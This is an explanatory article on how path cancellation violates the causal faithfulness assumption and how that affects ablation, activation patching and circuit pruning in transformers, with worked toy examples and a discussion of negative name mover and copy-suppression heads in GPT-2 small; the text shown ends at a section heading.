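# Cancelling pathways in transformers as violations of the causal faithfulness assumption

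## What is causal faithfulness, and what does ablating part of a transformer measure?

Causal faithfulness is an assumption researchers make when inferring causes from data. Under it, if one variable affects another, the two are statistically dependent, so knowing the first gives some information about the second. The assumption can fail because of path cancellation, in which a cause acts on its effect along two or more paths whose contributions offset each other. The data may then show no dependence, even when the effects along the individual paths are large.

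Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, contain paths like these. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network by analyzing its internal computation, commonly test a component by switching it off and checking whether the output changes. If the output hardly changes, they tend to leave the component out of the explanation. Leaving it out depends on an assumption very close to causal faithfulness, though that assumption developed in a different literature with its own vocabulary.

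### Causal graphs and what they imply about data

A causal graph is a diagram in which each point is a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. The arrows never form a cycle, so the diagram is often called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob and the gas connection together determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well any meat on the grill cooks. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The knob affects the flame only through the gas level, but if the graph leaves out the gas level, it has an arrow from the knob to the flame.

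Intervening on a variable means setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. For example, pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match would be an intervention on the flame. In the graph, this means "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. The intervention can change things downstream, such as how the meat cooks, but not things upstream, such as the knob's setting.

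Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, give the example of blood clots, which cause chest pain. Observing that a woman has no chest pain is some evidence that she has no clot, but removing her pain with a drug is not. They also use interventions to define two kinds of cause. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes the probability of Y for at least one way of fixing all the other variables. X is a total cause of Y if changing X changes the probability of Y when all the other variables are free to respond.

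Researchers often can't intervene and have to infer the graph from passive observations. This requires assumptions that connect the graph to statistics, the basic one being the causal Markov condition. It says that once you know the values of a variable's direct causes, you can learn nothing more about that variable except from its own effects. Someone who knows the flame level and knows there is meat on the grill learns nothing more by checking the knob. The Markov condition therefore lets researchers use the graph to predict independence in the data. If the graph has no connection of the right sort between two variables, they must be independent, meaning that learning the value of one doesn't change the odds on the other.

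The Markov condition alone is not enough to infer anything about whether X causes Y from the fact that they are independent. Zhang and Spirtes point out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independence when the Markov condition is the only constraint.

Causal faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It is the assumption that if the Markov condition, applied to the true graph, does not entail that X and Y are independent given a set of variables S, then X and Y are dependent given S. Together, the two assumptions imply that an independence holds in the population exactly when the graph entails it.

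That is enough to run an algorithm on. The best known is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) works through a small example. Suppose X and Y each cause Z, and Z causes W. PC begins with a line between every pair of the four variables. X and Y are independent in the data, so PC deletes the line between them. Among cases with the same value of Z, X and Y are each independent of W, so PC deletes the X–W and Y–W lines too. The remaining lines connect Z to X, Y and W, and PC then works out their directions. X and Y are independent without holding Z fixed, which rules out Z as a go-between or a shared cause, so both arrows must point into Z. The last arrow must run from Z to W, because an arrow from W to Z would make X and W independent without holding Z fixed, and they are not.

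PC deletes an edge when it finds an independence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists the procedure's assumptions: the Markov condition, causal faithfulness, no unmeasured common causes, and statistical tests that give the right answer. The deletion step does not distinguish an independence due to a missing link from one due to two links that cancel each other out.

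### The birth control pills

Germund Hesslow (1976) gave the standard example of two causal links in balance. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. So the pills raise the risk by one route and lower it by another.

Hesslow was arguing against theories on which a cause must raise the probability of its effect. In the version of his example in Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), the pills lower the overall chance of thrombosis among women who are under 35, don't smoke, and could otherwise easily become pregnant. Hitchcock thinks it is right to say both that the pills cause thrombosis and that they prevent it. Borrowing from the way physicists talk about forces, he separates the component effect along each route from the net effect of all of them. A woman in this group who refuses the pill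 for fear of clots, and uses no other contraception, is making a mistake, since the net effect is what matters to her. A manufacturer asked for a safer pill can't reply that the pills already prevent thrombosis on balance, because the request is about the harmful component, which it may be possible to remove while keeping the rest.

In Hitchcock's version the pills come out protective, so pills and thrombosis are still statistically dependent and causal faithfulness survives. Writers on causal discovery add the stipulation that the two routes balance exactly. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, write it as a pair of linear equations, with X for taking the pills, Z for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis:

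Z = αX

Y = βZ − γX, with γ = αβ

Substituting the first line into the second gives Y = αβX − αβX, which is zero whatever X is. The pills reduce pregnancy, so α is negative, and pregnancy promotes clots, so β is positive. Their product γ is therefore negative, which makes the direct term −γX positive, as it should be. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.4, taking the pills (X = 1) adds 0.2 to thrombosis directly and subtracts 0.2 through pregnancy. A real system also has random variation in each variable. When Averin and colleagues add noise terms to equations of this form, X still drops out, leaving Y = βε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ is the noise in Z and ε₂ the noise in Y. A statistician with unlimited data on pills and thrombosis would therefore find no association between them.

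Because pills and thrombosis are independent in the data, PC would delete the line between them. It would keep the lines from pregnancy to both, and since pills and thrombosis are independent without holding pregnancy fixed, it would point both arrows into pregnancy. The resulting graph makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy. A person would reject this from background knowledge, but Zhang and Spirtes show that the three-variable case is undetectable from the data alone, because the data fit the wrong graph perfectly.

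Measuring more variables helps a little. If the researcher also measures the blood-clotting chemical through which the pills do their harm, pills and thrombosis no longer have a direct arrow between them, so PC is right to delete the line. PC still gets the direction wrong at pregnancy, but the mistake can now be detected. Pills and thrombosis are independent when nothing is held fixed and also when both the chemical and pregnancy are held fixed, and no causal graph produces that combination by its structure alone. Zhang and Spirtes describe a cautious variant of PC that checks for this combination and leaves the direction undecided when it finds it.

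How much this matters to a working scientist depends on how often paths balance. The usual defence of causal faithfulness is a theorem that, in a linear system, the coefficients that produce an exact balance form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a smooth distribution have probability zero of balancing exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats causal faithfulness as a rule of method rather than a truth about causation. The rule is to prefer a graph that explains an independence over one that merely permits it. But the theorem assumes that nothing pushes the coefficients towards balance. Zhang and Spirtes give the example of a thermostat, which is designed so that whether the furnace is on now makes no difference to the temperature far enough ahead. The theorem also covers only exact balance, whereas a test on a finite sample can't distinguish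 a very weak dependence from none. Marx and colleagues note that apparent violations are surprisingly common in samples of realistic size.

### The sum inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. For every position it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The stream starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. If x is the stream entering an attention layer and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of its heads, the stream leaving the layer is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … Because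 layers only add to the stream, a component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding its opposite.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of what the stream holds there, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The other main components, called MLPs, also read from the stream and add to it, but they work on each position separately.

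After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. To study a particular behaviour, it helps to reduce the logits to one number. Wang and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John on a trip to a store, and then name John again as the giver of a drink. The text stops just before the recipient's name, so the right continuation is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which would put the odds of "Mary" against "John" at about 35 to 1, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since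 many other words could follow.

The logit difference is also convenient because the final state is a sum, so each component contributes a roughly separate term to the score (the rescaling step makes the separation slightly inexact). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide to the experiments described below, recommends including at least one measure of this sort because most effects add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and understate them elsewhere.

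A transformer is therefore a causal graph whose variables are its components. Each component's output stays in the stream until the end, so it has a direct path to the logits. Every later component can also read that output and respond to it, which creates many indirect paths. In GPT-2 small, 132 later heads can read the output of a head in the first layer. Whenever a later head reads an earlier one, the two heads and the logits form the same triangle as pills, pregnancy and thrombosis in Hesslow's example.

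A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, which makes up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. The most prominent group, the name mover heads, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

To check a circuit, researchers ablated everything outside it and compared its performance on the task with the full model's. They called the result the circuit's "faithfulness", an unfortunate name because the word already had a different meaning in causal discovery. Causal faithfulness is an assumption about how a system's statistics relate to its causal graph, whereas circuit faithfulness is a score for how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A circuit can score highly in a network where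 causal faithfulness fails.

### Ablation, and what researchers put in the gap

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else and seeing what changes. In the causal graph, this is an intervention, because the replacement overrides whatever the component would have computed. Wang and colleagues call it a knockout, geneticists' term for disabling a gene.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggest that zero is an arbitrary value: later components may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so removing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps whatever is constant across those texts and removes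 whatever varies, so the reference set determines what the ablation removes. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and no answer stands out. An average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which is a large part of the solution.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced a search algorithm called ACDC, reports the argument for this method. According to that argument, zeros and averages both push the network into states it never reaches on real text, so its behaviour there may be little evidence of how it normally works.

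Swapping in values from another input also lets researchers run the experiment in two directions. They use a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which is similar except for the detail that matters. In noising, they run the model on the clean input but replace a component's value with the one from the corrupted run. If the behaviour collapses, the component was necessary for it. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted input and insert the clean value. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Both methods are commonly called activation patching.

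Noising and denoising the same component can give different results, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns against treating them as mirror images. If either of two heads can supply the name "Mary" without the other, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies the name, whereas denoising either one restores the answer. If the two heads' outputs are useful only together, noising either one destroys the answer, but denoising just one does not restore it. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that noising by resample ablation therefore tends to miss important neurons when a model has redundancy.

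Ablation as described so far measures a total effect. The researcher changes one component, lets every later component recompute, and measures the output. The direct effect is the change that reaches the output along the component's own path while the other heads are kept from responding. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis. In Hesslow's example, the total effect is the pills' net effect, and the direct effect is one part of it.

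Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure direct effects. They ran the model on the original sentence and replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence with unrelated names, but only along chosen paths. To measure the head's direct effect on the logits, they chose the paths that go through the residual stream and the MLPs without passing through any other head. "Direct" is therefore again relative, here to a graph whose nodes are heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Replacing three of them, the name mover heads, made the logit difference drop sharply. Replacing two others made it rise, so those two normally push down the score for the right answer. Such heads are called negative heads.

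### Dropping whatever makes no difference

Researchers usually look for a circuit by elimination, and ACDC automates this procedure. It works backwards through the network from the output. For each connection, it replaces the value with a corrupted one, runs the model, and compares the result with the original. It drops any component or connection whose effect is below a set size, called the pruning threshold, and then tests whatever feeds into the ones it keeps.

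Like PC, ACDC starts with everything connected and removes a connection when a test finds no effect. ACDC intervenes whereas PC only observes, but intervening on a single variable can still miss a link when pathways cancel. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) gives an example in which gene A affects gene C directly and also affects gene B, which acts on C to keep it stable. When A is suppressed, B compensates and C does not change. In linear form, the effect of the first variable on the third is α₁₃ + α₁₂α₂₃, the direct coefficient plus the product of the two coefficients along the indirect path. When that sum is zero, intervening on the first variable does not change the third. Inferring "no link" from "no change" therefore requires interventional faithfulness, the assumption that intervening on a variable changes everything downstream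 of it.

The same cancellation can happen in a transformer. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head reads the early head's output and subtracts 2. Ablating the early head removes its 2, but it also removes the later head's −2, because the later head has nothing to respond to. The logit difference therefore stays the same. The early head has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of zero, so a search that selects heads by total effect will delete it.

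Interpretability researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they know the full wiring of the network and can set any value in it, including several at once, so they don't have to rely on single ablations. They are at a disadvantage because the theorem used to defend causal faithfulness covers only exact cancellation, while a pruning threshold can remove a head whose effect is only partly cancelled. If the later head cancels 1.8 of the 2 points, the total effect of the early head is 0.2, and any threshold above 0.2 removes it from the circuit.

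## When does an ablation that changes nothing hide a component that does something?

Laboratories can now switch off large numbers of genes one at a time and record what happens to the others. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2024) introduces interventional faithfulness to recover from such experiments the order in which variables act on one another. Given a chosen measure of distance between probability distributions and a threshold ε, a system is ε-interventionally faithful to its graph if intervening on a variable i shifts the distribution of another variable j by more than ε exactly when a directed path runs from i to j.

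A clean intervention can only change what is downstream of it, but it can leave a downstream variable unchanged if the paths between them cancel. In the linear three-variable system that Mazaheri and colleagues use, the first variable affects the third both directly and through the second, and nothing upstream acts on the first. If the first variable is scaled to have a variance of 1, its total effect on the third equals the covariance between them. An observer looking for an association and an experimenter changing the first variable therefore measure the same number, and when the two routes cancel, that number is zero and both find nothing. Intervening removes the influence of hidden common causes, but it doesn't separate the two routes.

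Chevalley and colleagues prove that a linear system with coefficients drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfies their assumption at ε = 0 with probability one. This repeats the measure-zero defence of causal faithfulness and has the same weakness. They also consider a weaker assumption, under which an intervention is guaranteed to change a variable's direct effects but not its indirect ones, and note that it allows some cancelling paths. It can't allow a cancelling triangle, because there the variable that fails to change is itself a direct effect. Every head in a transformer has a direct path to the output, so the weaker assumption doesn't cover the cases discussed here.

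### Two heads that nearly cancel

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference. A later head, B, reads what A wrote and adds −1.8. The other components add 1.5 between them, so the model scores 1.7. Suppose also that an ablated head adds nothing to the score and that B writes nothing when A is ablated. A researcher can then run these experiments:

| Experiment | A adds | B adds | Others add | Score | Change |
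|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | −1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | |
| Ablate A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Ablate B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | +1.8 |
| Ablate A, with B frozen at its usual output | 0 | −1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

A's total effect is 0.2 and its direct effect is 2.0. With B frozen, ablating A pushes the score below zero, so the model's output would favor the wrong answer. If B can respond, the score only falls to 1.5, which is 88% of the original. Ablating both heads also gives 1.5, because B has nothing to respond to once A is gone. A researcher could easily take these results as evidence that neither head matters much.

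Which heads pruning keeps depends on whether the rule uses the sign of the effect. A signed rule keeps a head only if ablating it lowers the score by more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this rule drops both heads and leaves a circuit that scores 1.5. At 0.1, it keeps A, because ablating A lowers the score by 0.2, but still drops B, because ablating B raises the score. The resulting circuit scores 3.5, about twice as much as the full model.

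A rule based on absolute effects keeps B at both thresholds, because B's effect has a magnitude of 1.8. At 0.1 it also keeps A, and the circuit reproduces the model's score of 1.7. At 0.5 it drops A, the head B responds to, so B writes nothing and the score is 1.5 again. Anyone studying that circuit would find that B suppresses something but couldn't see what.

### How close to zero is close enough?

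B doesn't cancel A exactly, so at ε = 0 the example satisfies interventional faithfulness. Statisticians met the same difficulty with causal faithfulness. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, explain that when a true correlation is small enough, the PC algorithm's test usually misses it, so the algorithm deletes a real link. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, point out that however large the sample, two routes can come so close to balancing that the data can't rule out an exact balance.

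The standard response is to make a stronger assumption. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) defines λ-strong faithfulness for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the graph leaves two variables connected when some set of other variables is held fixed, their partial correlation (the correlation that remains after holding that set fixed) must be larger than λ in absolute value. Ordinary causal faithfulness is the case λ = 0.

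Like λ, a pruning threshold sets the size below which an effect counts as absent. To put the example on λ's scale, suppose B always writes −0.9 times what A writes. Suppose also that A's contribution and the other components' contribution vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between A's output and the score is then about 0.10, compared with 0.71 without B. With any λ above 0.10, A therefore counts as unconnected to the score, even though B cancels only nine-tenths of its effect.

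λ and the pruning threshold differ in what happens as data accumulates. Chance correlations in n samples are typically about 1/√n in size, and *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) reports that the guarantee for PC holds with λ at about that level. A statistician with more data can therefore afford a smaller λ, and a few hundred prompts would be enough to show a correlation of 0.10. A researcher sets a pruning threshold by hand, usually to keep the circuit small, and a head with a total effect of 0.2 falls below a threshold of 0.5 after a million prompts just as it did after a hundred. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the threshold as arbitrary and objects that it turns graded measurements into a list of components that are causes and a list of those that aren't.

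An effect can be small because the links are weak or because strong links nearly cancel. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), a test kit for causal discovery on time series, simulates these cases separately. One set of experiments shrinks the coefficients towards zero, while others move them step by step towards full cancellation. λ-strong faithfulness rules out both cases. Zhang and Spirtes also define a more lenient condition, the k-Constraint, which requires the correlation to be at least k times the direct effect. It allows weak links but rules out strong links that produce almost no correlation.

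Someone who prunes a head and concludes that it does little relies on something like the k-Constraint. Zhang and Spirtes say the same of social scientists who drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the rest causally. In the example, A's total effect is a tenth of its direct effect, so the inference fails for any k above 0.1.

### Different reasons for a null result

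A fails the test because its two paths offset each other. If B wrote exactly −2.0, ablating A would change nothing and interventional faithfulness would be strictly false. With B at −1.8, only versions of the assumption that set a threshold are false. Other arrangements can produce the same null result, and some of them don't violate the assumption.

Suppose two heads, C and D, both read the prompt and neither reads the other. C adds 1 to the score and D subtracts 1. Ablating C lowers the score by 1, ablating D raises it by 1, and ablating both does nothing. Interventional faithfulness therefore holds for interventions on single heads, but a researcher who ablates a group at once and sees no change may wrongly conclude that every member is irrelevant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into components and looks for the ones that matter on each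 input, guards against this error by requiring that the unimportant components can be ablated in any combination without changing the output. Two components that can be ablated together but not separately therefore count as important.

Whether C and D violate the assumption also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network into variables. If C and D are in the same layer and the graph represents that layer as one variable, the variable has a direct path to the output but no effect on it, which is a strict violation.

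Removing more components can also do less damage. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search that ranks components and looks for the shortest run from the top of the list whose removal changes the model's prediction. Binary search finds this run quickly, but it works only if, whenever removing a run changes the prediction, removing any longer run does too. This condition failed on 11 to 28 percent of predictions. Removing the top components changes the inputs of those ranked below them, which then compute something different. Similarly, in the toy example, ablating B moves the score by 1.8, and ablating A as well brings it back to within 0.2 of its original value.

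Averaging can also hide an effect. A head might raise the score by 1 on half the prompts and lower it by 1 on the other half, so that ablating it leaves the mean unchanged. Chevalley and colleagues compare whole distributions, so their assumption can still hold in this case, because ablating the head would normally change the spread of scores even if the mean stayed the same. Mazaheri and colleagues also distinguish a change in a variable's mean from a change in its distribution. The null result comes from averaging the scores, and looking at the prompts separately would reveal the head's effect.

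In some systems, though, the whole distribution stays the same. Zhang and Spirtes, in their paper on detecting unfaithfulness, give the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they don't. The bell rings with probability 0.5 whichever way the first coin lands, even if someone places that coin by hand. Both versions of faithfulness are strictly false here, although the first coin changes the bell's probability of ringing by 0.6 once the second coin is known. Soares and colleagues describe a similar cancellation, in which a difference at one level of a hidden variable offsets the difference at another. In a language model, the hidden variable could be the type of prompt.

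The last possibility is redundancy. Mueller uses a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the usual test neither throw caused the break. In a network, two neurons might each be able to push a third close to its maximum, so that losing either one makes little difference. If both are active on every prompt in the dataset, ablating one may change nothing, which strictly violates interventional faithfulness even though no effect is negative.

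*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this arrangement as an OR gate and proves that denoising can recover all of its inputs but noising can't. It is less clear how often the arrangement occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add together, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

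Researchers had already found a related form, which philosophers call preemption. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had she missed. Backup heads similarly take over mainly when the heads that normally do the job are gone, so ablating one in the intact model can change nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same influence on the output for small changes, and the same effect when ablated singly. They differ only after the primary heads are removed.

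Ablating the earlier head gives the same results under preemption as under suppression. Suppose head P adds 2.0 to the score, and its backup adds nothing while P is working and 1.8 when P is gone. Ablating P lowers the score by 0.2, or by 2.0 if the backup is frozen, as with A. P also has two offsetting paths, because it adds to the score directly and prevents the backup from adding to it. Ablating the later head in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, since ablating B raises the score by 1.8 and ablating the backup does nothing.

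### Causes that don't pass along a chain

A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The boulder threatens the hiker by one path and prompts the escape by another, and the two paths cancel.

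Faithfulness can also fail when there is only one causal path. In a case that Zhang and Spirtes take from McDermott, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand just before he can press a detonator, so he presses it with his left. The bite changes which hand he uses, and pressing the button causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb goes off. The failure comes from the choice of variables, because the middle variable records which hand he uses, if any, while the explosion depends only on whether he presses the button. The measure-zero argument about balanced coefficients does not apply to such cases.

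Mueller reports conditions, due to Halpern, under which C depends on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. It is enough that B lies on every path from A to C and that A can bring about every value B can take. Most pairs of components in a neural network will fail both conditions, because many components jointly determine B and many paths bypass it. The entire residual stream at a given layer could serve as a bottleneck, since everything passes through it, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

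A case study of Pythia 70M, a small research language model, shows the practical consequence. Marks and colleagues had traced how the model continues numbered lists using features, which are patterns of activity that a separate small network extracts and people can often interpret. Their circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for runs of numbers, to features for increasing runs. The first search had left these out because it kept only what mattered for the final answer.

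Mueller recommends keeping at least some such local causes, but concedes that a graph containing all of them would be too large to interpret. The new circuit also includes features that respond to citation markers, which may reflect the test prompts more than how the model counts.

### Triangles everywhere

Zhang and Spirtes call the three-variable version of the birth control example an undetectable failure of causal faithfulness, because the data fit a wrong graph perfectly. The same can happen with head A, head B and the score. If B exactly cancelled A and also varied for other reasons, A and the score would be independent, but they would become dependent once B was held fixed. A wrong graph, in which A and the score both cause B and have no link between them, implies the same pattern.

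Zhang and Spirtes prove that, under the causal Markov condition and a mild assumption that the true graph has no superfluous arrows, every undetectable failure of faithfulness involves cancellation within a triangle, meaning three variables with a direct link between each pair. They conclude that undetectable failures are less likely in sparse graphs, which have fewer triangles. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (2026) applies their theorem to linear models, where any rival graph that explains the data through cancellation must contain a triangle in which two directly linked variables have a partial correlation of exactly zero.

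A transformer's causal graph is nearly as dense as a causal graph can be, because residual connections make each head's output available to every later layer and to the final sum. In GPT-2 small, any two heads in different layers form a triangle with the output, which makes 9,504 triangles before counting the MLPs. Sets of three heads in three different layers add another 380,160. If each layer read only the layer before it, there would be no triangles, because no component could feed directly into both the next layer and a later one.

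The order of the layers rules out the rival graph. That graph needs an arrow from the score back to B, but the model computes the score last. The dependence between A and the score when B is held fixed can then only come from a direct link. Testing causal faithfulness generally requires some knowledge of the causal structure, as Zhang and Spirtes observe, and a transformer's design provides that knowledge.

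### A network without noise

That argument required some of B's variation to come from something other than A. In the toy example, B always writes −0.9 times what A writes, so holding B fixed also holds A fixed and leaves no variation to learn from. This is determinism, where one variable exactly determines another, and Marx and colleagues list it alongside cancelling paths as a separate threat to causal faithfulness.

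*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X, and the PC algorithm deletes the link between them. X and Z are also independent given Y, as the graph entails, so PC deletes that link too. Z ends up connected to nothing, although both X and Y cause it. This happens without any paths cancelling, however strong the links are.

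In a transformer, the prompt acts as X for every component. Apart from random sampling of the output, the prompt fixes every activation, so all components are independent of one another given the prompt, however they are connected. If PC included the prompt as a variable, it would delete every link between components. Leaving the prompt out doesn't solve the problem, because the prompt is then a hidden common cause of them all. Soares and colleagues add that the relation needn't be exact. If one variable is nearly a function of a second, holding the second fixed can make dependences elsewhere almost disappear.

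Determinism also weakens the theorem about triangles. Spirtes and Zhang note that, if causes are understood as things one could intervene on, the assumption of no superfluous arrows is guaranteed to hold when every combination of values has nonzero probability. In a deterministic network, most combinations never occur. For instance, if one head always copies another, the two never take different values.

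Interventions supply the missing variation. Ablating A while B is frozen separates the two routes by putting the model in a state that no prompt would produce, in which B suppresses an answer that no component has promoted. The result calls for some caution, because the rest of the network may respond to this state in ways it never would on real text.

### What knowing the wiring changes

Every head in a transformer has a path to the output, so a missing causal path can't explain an ablation that changes nothing, as it might explain a null result in epidemiology. Instead, the head's effects along different paths may cancel, other components may be doing the same job, the head may be inactive on these prompts, or the chosen metric may not detect its effects.

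Because the model is deterministic, A's total effect on a given prompt with a given replacement value is exactly 0.2, with no sampling error. A threshold of 0.5 therefore makes the circuit smaller by excluding A, but it doesn't protect against mistaking noise for a cause.

The wiring is the same for every task, however, so researchers can't tell from it which connections affect the output on a particular one. To find out, they have to intervene, often on several components at once, and the number of possible experiments grows quickly. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but not all of the more than 10⁴³ possible groups.

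## How do negative name movers and copy-suppression heads work?

Two attention heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), behave much like head B in the toy example. Wang and colleagues found them while tracing how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Both heads lower the score of the right answer, "Mary". Later work showed that on ordinary text, 10.7 also lowers the scores of nearly every kind of word, and that this slightly improves the model's predictions.

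### The negative heads in the circuit

The circuit does something similar to a person who lists the names in the sentence, crosses out the one that occurs twice and gives the other. A few early heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which then attend less to "John". At the last word, "to", the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

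Wang and colleagues found the negative heads in the first step of their search, when they used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it substantially.

Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers because they resemble name movers but have the opposite effect. The more they attend to a name, the more they lower its score. To check whether this holds for names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, applied the head's transformation as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the input name is among the five highest-scoring output tokens. The three name movers all score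 above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. For the negative heads, the researchers first flipped the sign of the transformation, so a high copy score means the head lowers the name's logit. This negative copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model "hedge". The training loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. A head that trims confident predictions could reduce the loss on mistakes by more than it increases the loss elsewhere. The IOI sentences can't show this, because the model gets almost all of them right. They also found a hint that the heads weren't specific to names. When they gave the model 100 random tokens and then the same 100 again, the negative heads lowered the score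 of whichever token was due next.

### Copy suppression, step by step

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the text GPT-2 learned from. They concluded that its main role is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends back to the place where that token appeared.
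3. The head adds something to the residual stream that lowers the token's score.

The main example of copy suppression is "All's fair in love and war". At the word "and", the earlier layers predict "love", since a word that has just appeared often appears again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, so the model predicts "war" instead. When the head is ablated, the model continues with "love and love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about this research. Similarly, after "easy-to-guess" in a sentence about Adobe users, the head lowers the score of a second "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

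To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it passed a test for each step. The same token from the text had to be among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They read the predictions at that point by applying the final unembedding matrix early, a technique known as the logit lens. Eighty percent of the sample passed all three tests. This is weak evidence about what the head does on the remaining completions, since the sample included only those where its effect was largest.

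### What the weights show

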